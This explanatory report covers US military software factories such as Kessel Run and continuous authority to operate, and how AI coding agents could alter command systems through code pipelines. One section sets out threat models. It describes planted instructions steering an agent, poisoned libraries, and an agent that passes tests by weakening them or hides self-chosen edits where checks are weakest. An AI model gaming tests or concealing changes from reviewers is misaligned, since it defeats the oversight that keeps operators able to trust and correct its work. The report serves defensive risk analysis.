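# Software factories, continuous authority to operate and AI coding agents in military command systems

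## What software factories, authorities to operate and coding agents are

A software factory is a military organization with the people, tools and automated pipelines to write, test and release software continuously. The US armed forces have more than 50 of them, according to the Department of Defense's *The State of DevSecOps* (2025). Some, such as the Air Force's Kessel Run, write command systems, which are the software and networks commanders use to see the situation, plan and issue orders. An AI coding agent is an AI system that carries out multistep programming work by itself.

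An AI agent that only writes code can in principle change what a command system does, because the code determines what the system does. This is true even if the agent has no account on any command system and no means of sending an order. How far it holds in a particular factory depends on where the agent's edits go and what they must pass through before they reach the running system.

### The old way of delivering software, and what a factory changes

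For decades the Department of Defense bought software much as it bought aircraft. A program office wrote the requirements, a contractor spent years building to them, and testers saw the product near the end. Security assessors then examined the finished version, and an official used its state at that time to decide whether to let it run. Releases were rare and therefore large, and a substantial fix could require another assessment. Budgets were also split by phase, and the department still lists separate funding for development and maintenance among the causes of delay in its programs. The slow pace did give assessors a finished product and some time to examine it.

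A software factory releases small changes often. It uses DevSecOps, a practice that joins development, security and operations in one process, and runs on a DevSecOps platform, the shared tools and hosting that its teams use. The current official rules are in the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, 2026. (Since 2025 the administration has also called the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The instruction tells teams to test, scan for security problems and deploy continuously, instead of leaving these steps to the end, as the old model did. Much of the manual work is now automated, so fewer people handle a typical change.

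Under the old model, contractors often built software with their own tools. The Department of Defense wants the government to own the means of producing software, with contractors bringing their subject expertise to government factories and platforms.

The speed gain in practice is less certain than advocates suggest. The U.S. Air Force's *DoD Program Value*, a promotional page, lists bug and security fixes in minutes instead of weeks or months as a benefit, but gives no measurements. The 2025 report on DevSecOps, which drew on interviews with more than 75 leaders and practitioners, more modestly describes "pockets of excellence" across the Department. It also found that some programs build their own pipelines because the large shared factories do not meet their needs. A judgment about one factory's pipeline may therefore not apply to another's.

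### The vocabulary of code

The examples use an invented application that shows planners in an air operations center which airfields are open and how long their runways are. An air operations center is the headquarters system an air commander uses to plan, issue and monitor air operations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The store that holds a project's files and their earlier versions | One repository holds all the code of the airfield application |
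| Commit | One recorded set of edits | A developer corrects the runway display in two files and records both edits together |
| Merge | The step that brings commits into the shared version from which the team builds releases | A colleague approves the correction, and it enters the main version |
| Container | A package that holds a program together with the libraries and settings it needs to run | The application moves from a test server to the operations center as one package |
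| Pipeline | The automated sequence that builds, tests, scans and delivers each code change; official texts call it CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous deployment | The merge starts a build, a set of tests and a security scan |
| Control gate | A point in the pipeline where a change stops unless it meets set conditions | The scan finds a library with a known serious flaw, and the release stops |
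| Infrastructure as code | Text files that describe servers, networks and connections, from which tools set up the real ones | A one-line edit opens a connection between the application and a weather server |
| Integration layer | The software that carries and translates data between command applications, such as interfaces, message formats, data mappings and access rules | A mapping converts runway lengths from feet to metres before a planning tool reads them |

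In the Department of Defense's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, guidance for teams that use AI coding tools, "code" includes infrastructure scripts, tests and pipeline definitions as well as the application itself. An AI that "only writes code" might therefore write a network rule, the test meant to catch its own mistakes, or the file that sets the conditions of a control gate. Teams can forbid any of these, but they have to do so deliberately.

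The integration layer also needs closer scrutiny, because a commander's picture of the situation depends on it. The same guidance says AI is suited to writing data mapping layers and wrappers around interfaces because such work follows patterns and carries "limited functional risk". That seems right for a typical business application. In the airfield example, though, a lost conversion would turn a runway of 8,000 feet into one of 8,000 metres, more than three times its real length, and the planning tool would list it as suitable for aircraft that cannot land there.

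### The vocabulary of authorization

Before a military system runs, somebody has to answer for the risk. An authority to operate (ATO) is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system. The formal wording comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, and appears in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix B*, a software-security foundation's copy of an old NIST draft. There a senior official accepts the risk to missions, assets, individuals, other organizations and the nation, on the basis of an agreed set of security controls. An ATO is thus a decision to live with a risk, and it does not certify that the system is safe. For example, an official signs a letter that lets the airfield application run on a classified network although two minor flaws remain open. (Air planners use the same three letters for the air tasking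 order, the order that assigns aircraft to missions for a set period. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

The authorizing official is the person who accepts that risk for the government. For the airfield application, this could be a senior Air Force civilian, who could also withdraw the authority if the two flaws proved worse than the assessors thought.

Every ATO has an authorization boundary, which contains the hardware, software and connections that the authorization covers. NIST's *system boundary* entry excludes separately authorized systems to which the system connects. The airfield application and its database are therefore inside the boundary, while the planning tool that reads its runway lengths is outside and has its own authorization. The boundary divides responsibility but does not by itself stop data. A wrong runway length can still reach the planning tool, and the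 official who authorized that tool may never have looked at the code that produced the number.

Reciprocity means that one authorizing official accepts another's security evidence in place of a new assessment. For example, a Navy official who wants the airfield application accepts the Air Force's scan results instead of ordering new scans. The U.S. Air Force page calls this "Authorize Once, Use Many times". Under the 2026 instruction, factories produce standard machine-readable evidence and authorizing officials accept it, so that nobody repeats the work. Reciprocity does save work, but a gap in the first assessment carries over to every decision that relies on it.

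A continuous authority to operate (cATO) is a standing authorization based on the factory's platform, processes and people and on constant monitoring, so new releases need no separate authorization. The official no longer judges each version and has to trust the process that produces it, including any AI agent used in that process.

### What an agent does that a completion tool does not

Suppose the planners ask for the runway's surface to appear next to its length. With a code-completion tool, a developer opens the right file and starts typing, and the tool suggests the rest of the line, which the developer accepts or ignores. With a code-generation tool, the developer describes a function in a prompt and receives the whole block. The Department of Defense guidance draws the same distinction. With either kind of tool, a person chooses where the new code goes and looks at each piece as it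 arrives.

An agent receives the request itself. It searches the repository, finds that airfield data enters through a mapping file, and edits the mapping, the display and a test. It runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. Then it proposes a commit that changes perhaps six files, none of which the developer chose. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study by the US body that advises the government on science, describes agents as having some degree of autonomy and using tools to get information, check their results and initiate actions. Instead of accepting or refusing single lines, the developer now judges a finished piece of work and has to work out why the agent built it that way.

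The guidance on coding tools puts "agentic platforms" in a separate category, as tools with high capability and autonomy that need guardrails and execution limits. It focuses on tools that assist a human developer and leaves fully autonomous agents to later guidance. The review and testing rules in the 2026 instruction apply to all code that AI suggests or generates, without distinguishing between these types of tool.

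Indirect write access is the ability to change a running system through the code, configuration or pipeline that produces it, without an account on that system. The agent in the example never connects to the operations center, but its edit to the mapping file reaches the center when the pipeline builds and delivers the new version.

### Three ways a harmful change can arise

The first is unintentional error. AI systems write code with bugs in it, as people do, and the National Academies cite several studies that tried to measure the problem. Perry and colleagues found in 2023 that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one. Pearce and colleagues found security weaknesses in about 40 percent of the code that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, produced in their tests. Fu and colleagues found them in 24 to 29 percent of the AI-generated code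 they examined, which developers had committed to open-source projects. These figures come from tools several generations old, so the percentages should not be applied to today's agents.

They also count only security weaknesses, which automated scanners are good at finding. The lost conversion from feet to metres is not a security weakness, so these scanners are not designed to flag it. Vague requests cause another kind of error. The National Academies point out that requirements in ordinary language often lack precision, so software can meet them exactly as written and still not do what its users expected. If the planners never said which unit they wanted, the agent may choose the wrong one and still pass every test.

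A second possibility is an outsider, who has two routes in. One is to steer the agent by planting text in something it will read, such as a bug report or a library's documentation. The underlying model then treats the text as an instruction. The National Academies describe a broader form of this weakness in neural networks: an attacker can alter an input too slightly for a person to notice and still change the output drastically, and the same altered input often works on several different models. They are discussing systems such as those that recognize objects in images, and planted instructions work differently, but in both cases whoever controls the input gains some control over the output.

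The other route is to poison a component. Modern applications consist largely of other people's code, and each library brings in further libraries. An attacker who controls one of them can reach every system that includes it, and needs no AI to do so. An agent that adds libraries as it works gives the attacker more chances. Under the Department of War instruction, teams should consider whether an adversary might own or control a component, and whether a small, unaudited group decides what goes into it. The instruction also requires a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, and provenance, which is a verifiable record of where the software came from and how it was built. These records help to trace a bad component after somebody has identified it, but they cannot show that an unfamiliar component is harmless.

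Last, an agent may pursue an aim that its operators did not give it. In a mild case, a team asks an agent to fix a fault, and the agent gets the tests to pass by weakening the one that fails. In a grave case, the agent would work towards some end of its own and choose edits that look ordinary to a reviewer. More testing tends to find more accidental errors, but an agent with its own aim can put its change where the checks are weakest, as a capable outsider can, and it may already know the repository and its tests in detail. The 2026 instruction has no separate provision for this case. It calls all AI-generated code "unverified input", which is a sensible default but protects the system only as far as the verification works.

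The pipeline's checks have to catch faults from all three causes. A control gate receives a changed file, in which the missing conversion looks the same whether it came from a slip, a planted instruction or the agent's own purpose. A test that compares the displayed length of a known runway with the true figure would catch it in every case, provided the agent could not also rewrite the test.

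## Finding out which command systems a factory feeds

The damage a bad change can do depends on where the changed code runs. An error in software that plans air refueling could leave aircraft short of fuel, while one in a room-booking tool is a nuisance. Anyone judging a pipeline therefore has to know which systems receive its releases, who uses them, and which other systems use their data.

Official labels help only a little. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Software Ecosystem*, a public directory, divides 21 organizations into 13 that provide an "operational capability" and eight that provide an "enterprise service". The second group includes both a low-code platform for staff who are not programmers and three engineering groups that write software for weapons and mission computers, where an error could kill somebody. Products also differ widely within one factory. Kessel Run's entry ranges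 from air tasking orders and targeting to Puckboard, an application for scheduling aircrews.

### Kessel Run's beginnings

Kessel Run started in 2017, just after the Air Force dropped AOC 10.2, a late and over-budget upgrade of its air operations centers. Jeremiah Sanders, who worked in the program office for the centers before he helped set up Kessel Run, said the upgrade had wasted ten years and $430 million without delivering a line of code, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *How Software Factories Position DOD to Win*. He was speaking at an event held by VMware, which had bought Pivotal, the company whose staff trained Kessel Run's first teams, so he had good reason to draw a sharp contrast between the two programs.

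The failure left planners with the Theater Battle Management Core System, which the Air Force had fielded in 2000. Sanders recalled that some of them had given up on their official software and used whiteboards, Microsoft Office and hand calculations, even to work out where to drop bombs. At the center in Qatar, the refueling plan alone took eight to twelve hours a day, and planners started again if something changed. One person worked out the plan in a spreadsheet, another typed the result into a planning toolkit, and a third watched for typing errors.

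Jigsaw, Kessel Run's tanker-planning tool, replaced this routine. In 2018 the Air Force said the tool saved about $214,000 a day in logistics and fuel, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force Software Revolution* (2019) repeated the figure. That would be about $78 million over a full year. The magazine didn't show how the figure was calculated, so it is best treated as a claim by the tool's owner. It is easier to accept that planners relied on Jigsaw, since Katz and Ising (2021), writing for Kessel Run, reported that the center in Qatar had used it for every refueling mission in 2020.

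Kessel Run also sped up. It delivered its first product to airmen in less than three months, and Sanders later spoke of 4,000 deliveries a year, or about eleven a day across all products. He called putting code into production a "non-event". Making releases this routine is an achievement for a software factory, but people tend not to look closely at routine releases, so a harmful change could go unnoticed.

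Another early tool, Slapshot, builds the master air attack plan, which matches aircraft to missions before planners write the air tasking order. Kessel Run rapidly scaled it up for the evacuation flights from Afghanistan in August 2021, as the Taliban took over the country. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF’s Software Startup, Kessel Run, Pivots ‘Back to the Future’*, retired Col. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, credits Slapshot with helping to bring out more than 123,000 people safely. That figure covers the whole airlift, so it doesn't show how much the software contributed. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) also lists the evacuation and support during the war in Ukraine among Kessel Run's successes, but gives no details.

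A list of the systems a factory feeds can quickly go out of date, because a system's use can change in a crisis. Slapshot, a tool for planning air attacks, became at short notice a tool for moving civilians out of Kabul. The same code then carried different risks, and a list made a month earlier would have given the wrong use for it. A crisis also gives a factory its strongest reason to hurry a release.

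### KRADOS and the data its applications share

For its first three years, Kessel Run released separate applications, each for one part of a planner's work. The Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS) joins them. In November 2020, the 609th Air Operations Center, which runs air operations in the Middle East from Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, complained that the old system was still causing problems and asked when it could have KRADOS, even if the new suite was difficult at first. Kessel Run delivered it three weeks later. The suite was in place in December, and Kessel Run announced it on January 12, 2021.

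The 609th first built an air tasking order with KRADOS in early May, apparently of 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run*, a page that collects the magazine's coverage. The older Theater Battle Management Core System stayed in service alongside KRADOS until November 20, 2022, when Kessel Run replaced the old system completely at the 609th. AFCENT, the Air Force's command for the Middle East, said this was the first time the 609th had built and flown its air tasking and airspace control orders without the old system or its attack-planning toolkit.

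The Jigsaw application produces the tanker plan, which sets out the available refueling, and Slapshot uses that plan to produce the master air attack plan. Other parts of the suite manage the airspace, develop the air tasking order and show commanders friendly forces. One of these, MaiTai, displays which assets are available. GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run’s New Software* described the applications as connected by data streams and supported by a mix of cloud and local hosting. Some planning steps that used to take eight hours were taking two or three. Col. Richard Lopez, who then led Kessel Run, attributed the gain to the suite as a whole rather than to any single application.

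Lt. Col. Max Reele, then Kessel Run's deputy commander, argued in 2021 that the links were the purpose of the work. Without them, he said, the factory would have built only "better ways of doing individual tasks". If an attack plan does not update when the tanker plan changes, it goes out of date as soon as a tanker breaks down, and somebody has to notice and correct it by hand.

The links can also pass on mistakes. Suppose a change to the code between Jigsaw and Slapshot shifts every refueling time by one hour. Jigsaw would still show the tanker planners the correct plan, but Slapshot would show the attack planners one that was internally consistent and an hour off. Fighters would arrive at a refueling point with no tanker there. In the old routine, one person typed in the tanker plan while another watched, so both saw every number. They were slow and surely missed some errors, but a direct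 link has no such check unless Kessel Run adds one.

How well the links worked at first is uncertain. Ken McDougall, the product director, said in 2021 that users could "theoretically" see tanker plans reflected in the attack plan without a break, but admitted that the suite did not quite do this yet. He expected users to find the faults and Kessel Run to fix them quickly. For a time the 609th could run the old and new systems side by side, which let planners compare the results, though Kessel Run valued the arrangement mainly for user feedback. Planners could no longer make that comparison after the 609th retired the old system.

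Kessel Run used feature flags, which turn a function on or off at a given site, and supported installations that differed from one another. These differences had already delayed the suite, and Katz and Ising called the resulting problems "incredibly painful". A change can pass its tests in one configuration and misbehave in another, so a list of systems needs more than the name "KRADOS". It also needs the site, the version and the functions that are switched on there.

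Sites differ even more across the Air Force's 21 air operations centers. The fielded version of their system, officially the AN/USQ-163 Falconer, is still Increment 10.1. Block 20, the modernization built around KRADOS, has started to reach other centers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*. In 2022 Lopez named the 613th Air Operations Center in Hawaii as the next major focus. Kessel Run also maintains the older software, so its releases can reach a center that has never used KRADOS.

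Not all the modernized code starts at Kessel Run, either. Under a program called AppTX, Parsons, General Dynamics Information Technology and Astrion are moving older applications to the cloud. In spring 2026 Kessel Run added Project DUNE, which is meant to connect old local hardware with cloud applications through a common format for describing data. Col. Brian Viola, its new head, said that without such a standard each center would remain a closed system needing its own adjustments, according to Newsinfo's Russian-language report *ВВС США свяжут старое оборудование центров управления операциями с облаком*. The common format is also meant to let older software exchange data with AI systems.

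DUNE is a clear example of an integration layer. The current patchwork of private arrangements slows Kessel Run down, but a faulty adjustment for one center stays there. With one shared format, a faulty definition could affect every center that uses it, but a team could test that format far more thoroughly than 21 private arrangements.

### Who writes the code since 2025

Kessel Run became known for teams in which airmen and government civilians wrote code alongside contract engineers paid by the hour. In March 2025 Lopez announced that this would end. Under a model he called "government-led, vendor-managed", one vendor handles each group of products and its employees write the code. Government engineers manage the work, and the government still owns the code.

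A senior engineer who had worked at Kessel Run since 2019 told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was "back to the future", meaning a return to the methods that had produced unfit software for the department for decades. The engineer spoke anonymously for fear of repercussions, and at least one former employee had similar concerns. Lopez rejected the comparison. He said government staff would work with the vendor every day, rather than hand over a list of requirements and wait years for a result, and the factory would keep its DevSecOps practices. He also expected better accountability from one vendor that had to deliver a whole product, an arrangement industry had asked for.

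Bryon Kroger, one of the founders, took a position between them. He now runs Rise8, a company that develops military software, and so has an interest in how the Air Force buys it. He thought Kessel Run was already "failing" by 2022. The Air Force lent it coders for six months at a time, half the staff turned over every six months, and those who stayed for three years then moved to jobs without coding. He agreed that vendors should do the work, because the Air Force could not wait for its own people to gain ten years of experience. But he thought the plan would succeed only if the officials who manage the contracts understood software very well. The anonymous engineer doubted that many people knew how to write such a contract.

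Beachkofski was worried about the job title of product manager. Kessel Run's product managers had answered to users and had to make sure the software did what those users needed. A conventional program manager watches cost, schedule and contract performance. The difference matters for catching harmful changes, because a shifted refueling time adds no cost and delays no milestone, but someone who knows how tanker crews work is much more likely to notice it.

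If a coding agent enters such a pipeline, the vendor's engineers would probably direct it, and the government's engineers would see its output. How well the government's engineers could judge that output would depend on how well they still know the code. The old mixed teams included government coders, but a team that loses half its people every six months does not know its own code well either. Whether those teams were a safeguard therefore depends on who was on them.

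### The next-generation air operations center

On February 18, 2026, Kessel Run announced a search for a successor to the current air operations center system. Its *Program Announcement* (2026) lists AI and machine learning "to accelerate decision-making" first among its interests, followed by better ways to combine and display data, stronger cybersecurity, and software designed for the cloud. It includes the difficulty of connecting old systems to new ones among the risks.

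The AI in the announcement would be part of the product and help planners make sense of flight, intelligence and threat data. The announcement contains nothing about AI that writes the code. The two uses are easy to confuse, and a bidder may well offer both. An AI that recommends missions would work from the same tanker plans and airspace data as the human planners, so if a coding agent mapped the data incorrectly, the error could mislead the AI as well as the planners.

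Details made public in spring give some idea of how the work would be divided. Defense One's *Air Force wants AI in its air-ops command-and-control system* (2026) reported in May that the Air Force wants a prime contractor to act as systems integrator, responsible for making other companies' parts work together. That role would put the contractor close to the integration layer. It would need a cloud suitable for at least Secret data and a top-secret facility clearance. The statement of need, which would show the Air Force's requirements in more detail, is not public.

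The system also has to keep working when a center loses its outside connections, since an enemy would try to cut them in a war. A factory can usually withdraw a faulty release from a connected site quickly, but a center that lost its link just after installing one would have to manage with what it has.

Kessel Run first planned to issue a draft request for proposals in August 2026 and the final request in November, and to award a contract in June 2027. By August the Air Force was aiming for a draft in September and the final request in January 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Mulls Draft Solicitation On Future Air Operations Center Weapon System*. Whether the draft went out in September is unconfirmed. There is little time for further delay, because the current contract runs out in summer 2027. Under that contract, awarded in 2022, the defense contractor SAIC maintains and modernizes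 the current system. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts its value at $374 million and Defense Daily at $319 million.

It is also unclear how the new program relates to Block 20. The February announcement mentions building on present efforts but does not name Block 20, and Air & Space Forces Magazine took the omission as a sign that the two may be separate. A center could therefore run old Falconer software, KRADOS and parts of a successor, from different suppliers, together for some years.

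The number of suppliers is likely to grow for another reason. Kessel Run's products are meant to fit into the Air Force's battle network, which links sensors, data processing and command software. The Vanguard USA's *Air Force folds 50 programs into $4.5B Megatron vehicle* reported in October 2026 that a planned contract vehicle called Megatron would bring together more than 50 of the network's programs, with a ceiling of $4.5 billion, and let the Air Force move work between qualified vendors. The Air Force had made no awards by then. Its officials sensibly want to avoid depending on any one company, but frequent changes of vendor could mean that the people who know a piece of code are no longer working on it when it fails.

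### Factories across the services

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force software factories* counted 17 software factories, three engineering groups and two enterprise services in the Air Force in August 2022, when the service was already considering reorganizing them. The other services have their own. The table covers the factories that feed command systems and others often mentioned with them. Its last column is inferred from public descriptions of where products are hosted. Hosting matters because the rules for a continuous authority to operate distinguish factories that run their own products from those that ship them elsewhere. The public descriptions do not show where an authorization boundary runs, so a reviewer needs the authorization documents to determine that.

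| Factory | Owner | What it feeds | Where its code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessel Run | Air Force | Air operations centers, targeting, emergency response at bases, crew scheduling | Both: its own cloud environments and equipment at the centers |
| Kobayashi Maru | Space Force | Space command and control | Mostly inside: it hosts 31 mission applications on its platform |
| Platform One | Air Force | Other factories and programs, through shared tools and components | Both: inside on its managed platform, elsewhere for everything its customers install |
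| Rogue Blue | Air Force | Planning for US Strategic Command and nuclear command and control | Elsewhere: it integrates software with the customers' production systems |
| Unified Platform | Air Force, for US Cyber Command | Cyber operations | Mostly inside: teams build and operate in its cloud |
| Space CAMP | Air Force Research Laboratory | Space Force mission applications | Largely elsewhere: it uses several hosts, including Platform One |
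| BESPIN | Air Force | Mobile applications for the force | Elsewhere: on phones and tablets |
| The Forge | Navy | Combat systems of surface ships | Elsewhere: aboard ships |
| Overmatch Software Armory | Navy | Applications for the fleet's command networks | Elsewhere: aboard ships and at shore sites |
| Army Software Factory | Army | Applications that soldiers build while they learn | Depends on the application |
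| Marine Corps Software Factory | Marine Corps | Applications that marines build while they learn | Depends on the application |

Kobayashi Maru is the factory most like Kessel Run. It too grew out of a troubled program, the Joint Space Operations Center Mission System, which was meant to help the military track objects in space and command its forces there. The program switched to short development cycles in August 2018 and had finished two, of about 90 days each, by June 2019. One early application cut a daily task from four hours to five minutes. According to the U.S. Air Force directory, the platform now moves software into production in "hours not days". Because Kobayashi Maru hosts these applications itself, its staff can in principle see a fault in operation and withdraw the release, whereas a factory that ships its code to someone else's system has to rely on that system's operators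 for both.

Platform One is a harder case because it builds few command applications of its own. It offers Iron Bank, a store of security-checked containers; Big Bang, a software package with which a program can set up its own DevSecOps platform; and Party Bus, a platform that it runs for its customers. A laboratory that develops missile-warning software uses Big Bang, Space CAMP uses Party Bus, and an electronic warfare squadron also builds on Platform One. A flaw in one widely used container could end up in software at all three, including systems that Platform One's staff have never heard of. Its customers' software bills of materials are therefore a better guide to the systems it feeds than a list of the applications it writes.

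Rogue Blue probably has the most serious possible consequences of any factory in the table. It provides a development platform to teams that write planning software for US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces. The platform has separate areas for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. The directory does not show whether any AI coding tool has access to those areas, so a reviewer should not assume either answer.

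The two Navy factories listed supply software for ships. The Forge, in Maryland, works on combat systems, the software a crew uses to track threats and direct the ship's weapons. (FORGE is also the abbreviation for the Space Force's next ground system for missile warning, and the name of a BESPIN team that works on mobile and cloud infrastructure.) The Overmatch Software Armory is a cloud environment where teams build and test applications for the fleet. It is part of Project Overmatch, the Navy's effort to connect its ships, aircraft and command posts. Ken Kato, one of Kessel Run's first hires, later created another Navy factory, Black Pearl.

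Starting from a service's best-known factory can be misleading. The Army Software Factory in Austin, Texas, for example, exists largely to teach soldiers to write software. A reviewer interested in NGC2, the Army's new command system, has to look instead at the pipelines of Anduril and its suppliers. The Army recently awarded Anduril, a defense company, up to $1.8 billion to bring NGC2 to I Corps, one of its large field headquarters. The Marine Corps has a software factory in Austin similar to the Army's. It was new when *Software Factories at DOD* (2023), a GovCIO Media & Research publication paid for by a vendor, featured it.

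Training factories and makers of office tools can usually go to the bottom of the list. BESPIN's first projects, for example, were an application for aircraft maintenance chiefs and a replacement for 40-year-old software that tracked aircrew qualifications. An error in these could ground an aircraft or send up a crew member whose certificate has lapsed, but commanders don't use them to give orders. The exception is an application whose data starts to be used for command. If a staff officer begins copying aircraft availability from a maintenance tool into the day's plan, the tool then feeds a command system, however the directory lists it. The planners who use the numbers are more likely than the factory to know this.

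## Obtaining and keeping a continuous authority to operate

A list of the systems that receive a factory's software shows where a bad change could do harm. The kind of authority the factory holds determines whether anyone outside the factory has to approve the change first.

With an ordinary ATO, a team that makes a significant change has to document it and may have to go back to the authorizing official. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how poorly this suits software that changes often. "Significant" has no precise definition, and one official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a few staff. A program manager can release an update and hope the official would have agreed, or hold it for months. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes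 for known faults were waiting for an ATO. The study gives too little detail to check this claim, but the claim helps explain why people in these programs see the wait itself as a danger.

A cATO removes most of that wait, but only for factories that already have an ATO.

### Kessel Run's version and the 2022 memo

Bryon Kroger, who founded Kessel Run and now runs Rise8, coined the term. According to Rise8's *cATO Playbook* (2023), the Air Force authorizing official Lauren Knausenberger approved the first cATO for Kessel Run on April 18, 2018. The first applications to use it, Raven and Marauder, ran on the military's Secret-level network. By Rise8's account, Kessel Run could then produce a complete and current authorization package for every release. The factory assembled the evidence automatically, so an assessor could still have read it for any version.

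Other organizations then adopted the name but skipped much of the work, a practice Rise8 calls "Shadow ATO". Rise8 is a vendor in this market, so it has an interest in making its rivals look careless. But Jason Weiss, then the Department of Defense's chief software officer, made a similar, milder complaint in 2022. He told reporters that the services had caused confusion by using the term in different ways, Federal News Network reported.

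That February, David McKeown, the Department of Defense's senior information security officer, set a common standard in a memo titled *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*. The memo requires an authorizing official to demonstrate three competencies before a system can move to a cATO.

One is continuous monitoring. The system has to feed the state of all its security controls (individual safeguards, such as rules about who may log in) into a dashboard, as close to real time as is feasible. People can still check some controls by hand, on a slower schedule. McKeown also wanted officials to monitor the connections between systems, since military systems rarely run alone. That makes sense for a linked suite like KRADOS, but the memo is about the security of those connections, which doesn't ensure that the data they carry, such as refueling times, is correct.

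A continuous authority to operate requires active cyber defense, the ability to respond to an attack as it happens. McKeown ruled that scanning and patching alone do not meet this requirement. The authorizing official must stay in constant contact with US Cyber Command and with the system's cybersecurity service provider, the organization that monitors the system for attacks.

The last competency is a secure software supply chain. The factory must follow one of the department's approved reference designs, which are templates for building a DevSecOps platform. McKeown wrote that the purpose was to prevent human errors, interference by outsiders and "unintended code". A faulty edit by an AI coding agent would fit that last phrase, although he wrote before such agents were in common use.

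The authorizing official decides that the system is ready for a cATO and tells the chief information security officer of the service or agency. The two take the evidence to the department's chief information security officer, who makes the decision. A cATO has no expiry date and lasts as long as the system maintains the required view of its risks. The underlying ATO stays in force, and the cATO changes only the requirements for renewing it.

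Ordinary ATOs usually last one to three years, according to Carroll. The time limit is a crude safeguard, since a system can deteriorate the day after the ATO is signed, but it forces someone to review the whole system again. Under a cATO, no one has to do that review until monitoring detects a problem.

### What the assessors examine

The detailed procedure is in the Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*, an undated document that Carroll places in 2024. An applicant needs a current ATO with no findings rated "High" or "Very High". Its platform must also have reached the monitoring stage of the Risk Management Framework, the department's procedure for authorizing systems. Assessors then examine the platform, processes and people. They review evidence, interview staff, score what they find and draft a recommendation.

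The platform has to produce a software bill of materials for itself and for each product that passes through it. The factory archives these lists and explains how it would use them when somebody publishes a new vulnerability. It also scans the files that define its servers and networks before applying them.

For the processes, the factory describes every control gate, including what closes it, what reopens it and who responds to the alert. It then demonstrates each gate, in a test environment if necessary, or provides screenshots of the gate's output. It must also describe what happens when something exceeds the agreed risk tolerance. A demonstration proves that a gate closes on the fault the team chose to test. Screenshots are weaker evidence, and neither method shows which faults the gate would miss.

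A qualified third party must also carry out a penetration test, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The test is due "within 90 days and annually thereafter", but the criteria don't specify when the 90 days begin. It covers both the development environment and the operational one. At Kessel Run's claimed 4,000 deliveries a year, a yearly test of the running software covers one version out of thousands. The test of the development environment probably stays valid for longer, because a pipeline changes less often than its products. It is also directly relevant to whether an outsider could reach a coding agent or its instructions.

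The application package is long, so the table lists only the documents most useful for judging an AI agent in a pipeline. The last column is an inference, because the criteria contain nothing about AI agents.

| Document | What it contains | What it could reveal about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management strategy | The factory's risk tolerances and its way of tracking insider and outside threats | Whether anyone has considered the agent as a possible insider threat |
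| Authorization boundary diagram | Data flows and details of all external connections | Whether the underlying model runs inside the boundary or somewhere else |
| Security assessment plan | Threat models, manual code reviews, automated tests and penetration tests | Which of the agent's changes a person reads |
| Software bills of materials | The components of the platform and of each product | Which new libraries have arrived since the agent started work |
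| Control gate descriptions | The triggers that open and close each gate | Which kinds of fault would stop the agent's change |
| Audit log analysis | How the factory collects, reviews and keeps its logs | Whether the logs separate the agent's actions from those of the developer using it |
| Organization chart and training records | Roles, separation of duties and access limits | Who directs the agent and answers for its work |

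In March 2024 the department added a manual, the *DevSecOps Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* (Smiley, 2024). MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, summarized it on release. Assessors using the guide check whether the factory has enough information, including cyber operations reports of unexpected changes, to analyze its risk continuously against agreed tolerances. Anchore (2024), a security software vendor, reported that the guide also introduced specific security and development metrics.

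### How a factory loses its cATO

The cybersecurity service provider will probably notice trouble first. Suppose its sensors pick up strange traffic from the server that runs the airfield application. The provider and the security control assessor, who checks safeguards for the authorizing official, investigate and fix what they can. If the problem is outside the agreed thresholds, either may open a review of the cATO. The department's chief information security officer then decides whether to revoke it.

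McKeown's memo gives an open-ended list of grounds for revoking a continuous authority to operate: a poor security posture found through monitoring or an outside assessment, a change in how much risk the department will tolerate, or an incident caused by careless security practice.

A factory that loses its cATO can return to its original ATO. Under the memo, a system can lose the cATO for a time "without any loss of existing ATO", while the evaluation criteria require the previous authorizing official to approve the return. In either case, the software would normally keep running, and new releases would go through the slower procedure again.

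Revocation is therefore a weak remedy for a harmful change that has already reached a command system. It restricts what the factory may release next, but somebody else has to withdraw the bad version. It could even delay the repair, since the repair is also a release. The threat of revocation is probably more useful for getting the factory to maintain its monitoring.

The thresholds also determine which problems people notice, and they mostly concern vulnerabilities, configurations and signs of attack. If an agent's edit moved every refueling time by an hour, it would add no vulnerability and cause no unusual traffic, so it would not trigger a review unless a planner spotted it and the factory treated the report as a security matter. The service provider is poorly placed to catch such an error. Carroll describes a related conflict, in which the teams that watch for attacks ask for administrative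 access to mission applications they do not fully understand and could cause the kind of outage they are supposed to prevent.

### Code that stays inside the boundary and code that leaves it

The criteria allow a factory to apply in two situations, which differ in where the finished software runs.

In the main arrangement, the factory develops software and runs it in its own production environment, all within a single authorization boundary. The official example is Platform One's Party Bus. The factory's cATO then covers the whole route from the developer's edit to the running application. The factory can monitor its software in operation and replace it quickly. Carroll writes that when software is designed to run on such a shared platform, the platform can automatically satisfy more than 80 percent of the required security controls, leaving the customer's team to handle only the rest. This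 figure counts controls, so it gives little indication of how much of the risk the platform addresses.

The other situation involves at least two boundaries. The official example is the Forge, which has an ATO for building software but delivers it to Navy ships, each with its own ATO. The factory and the ship need an agreement for sending software to the ship and returning test results and feedback to the factory. The department wants these transfers to be seamless and relies on reciprocity to achieve this.

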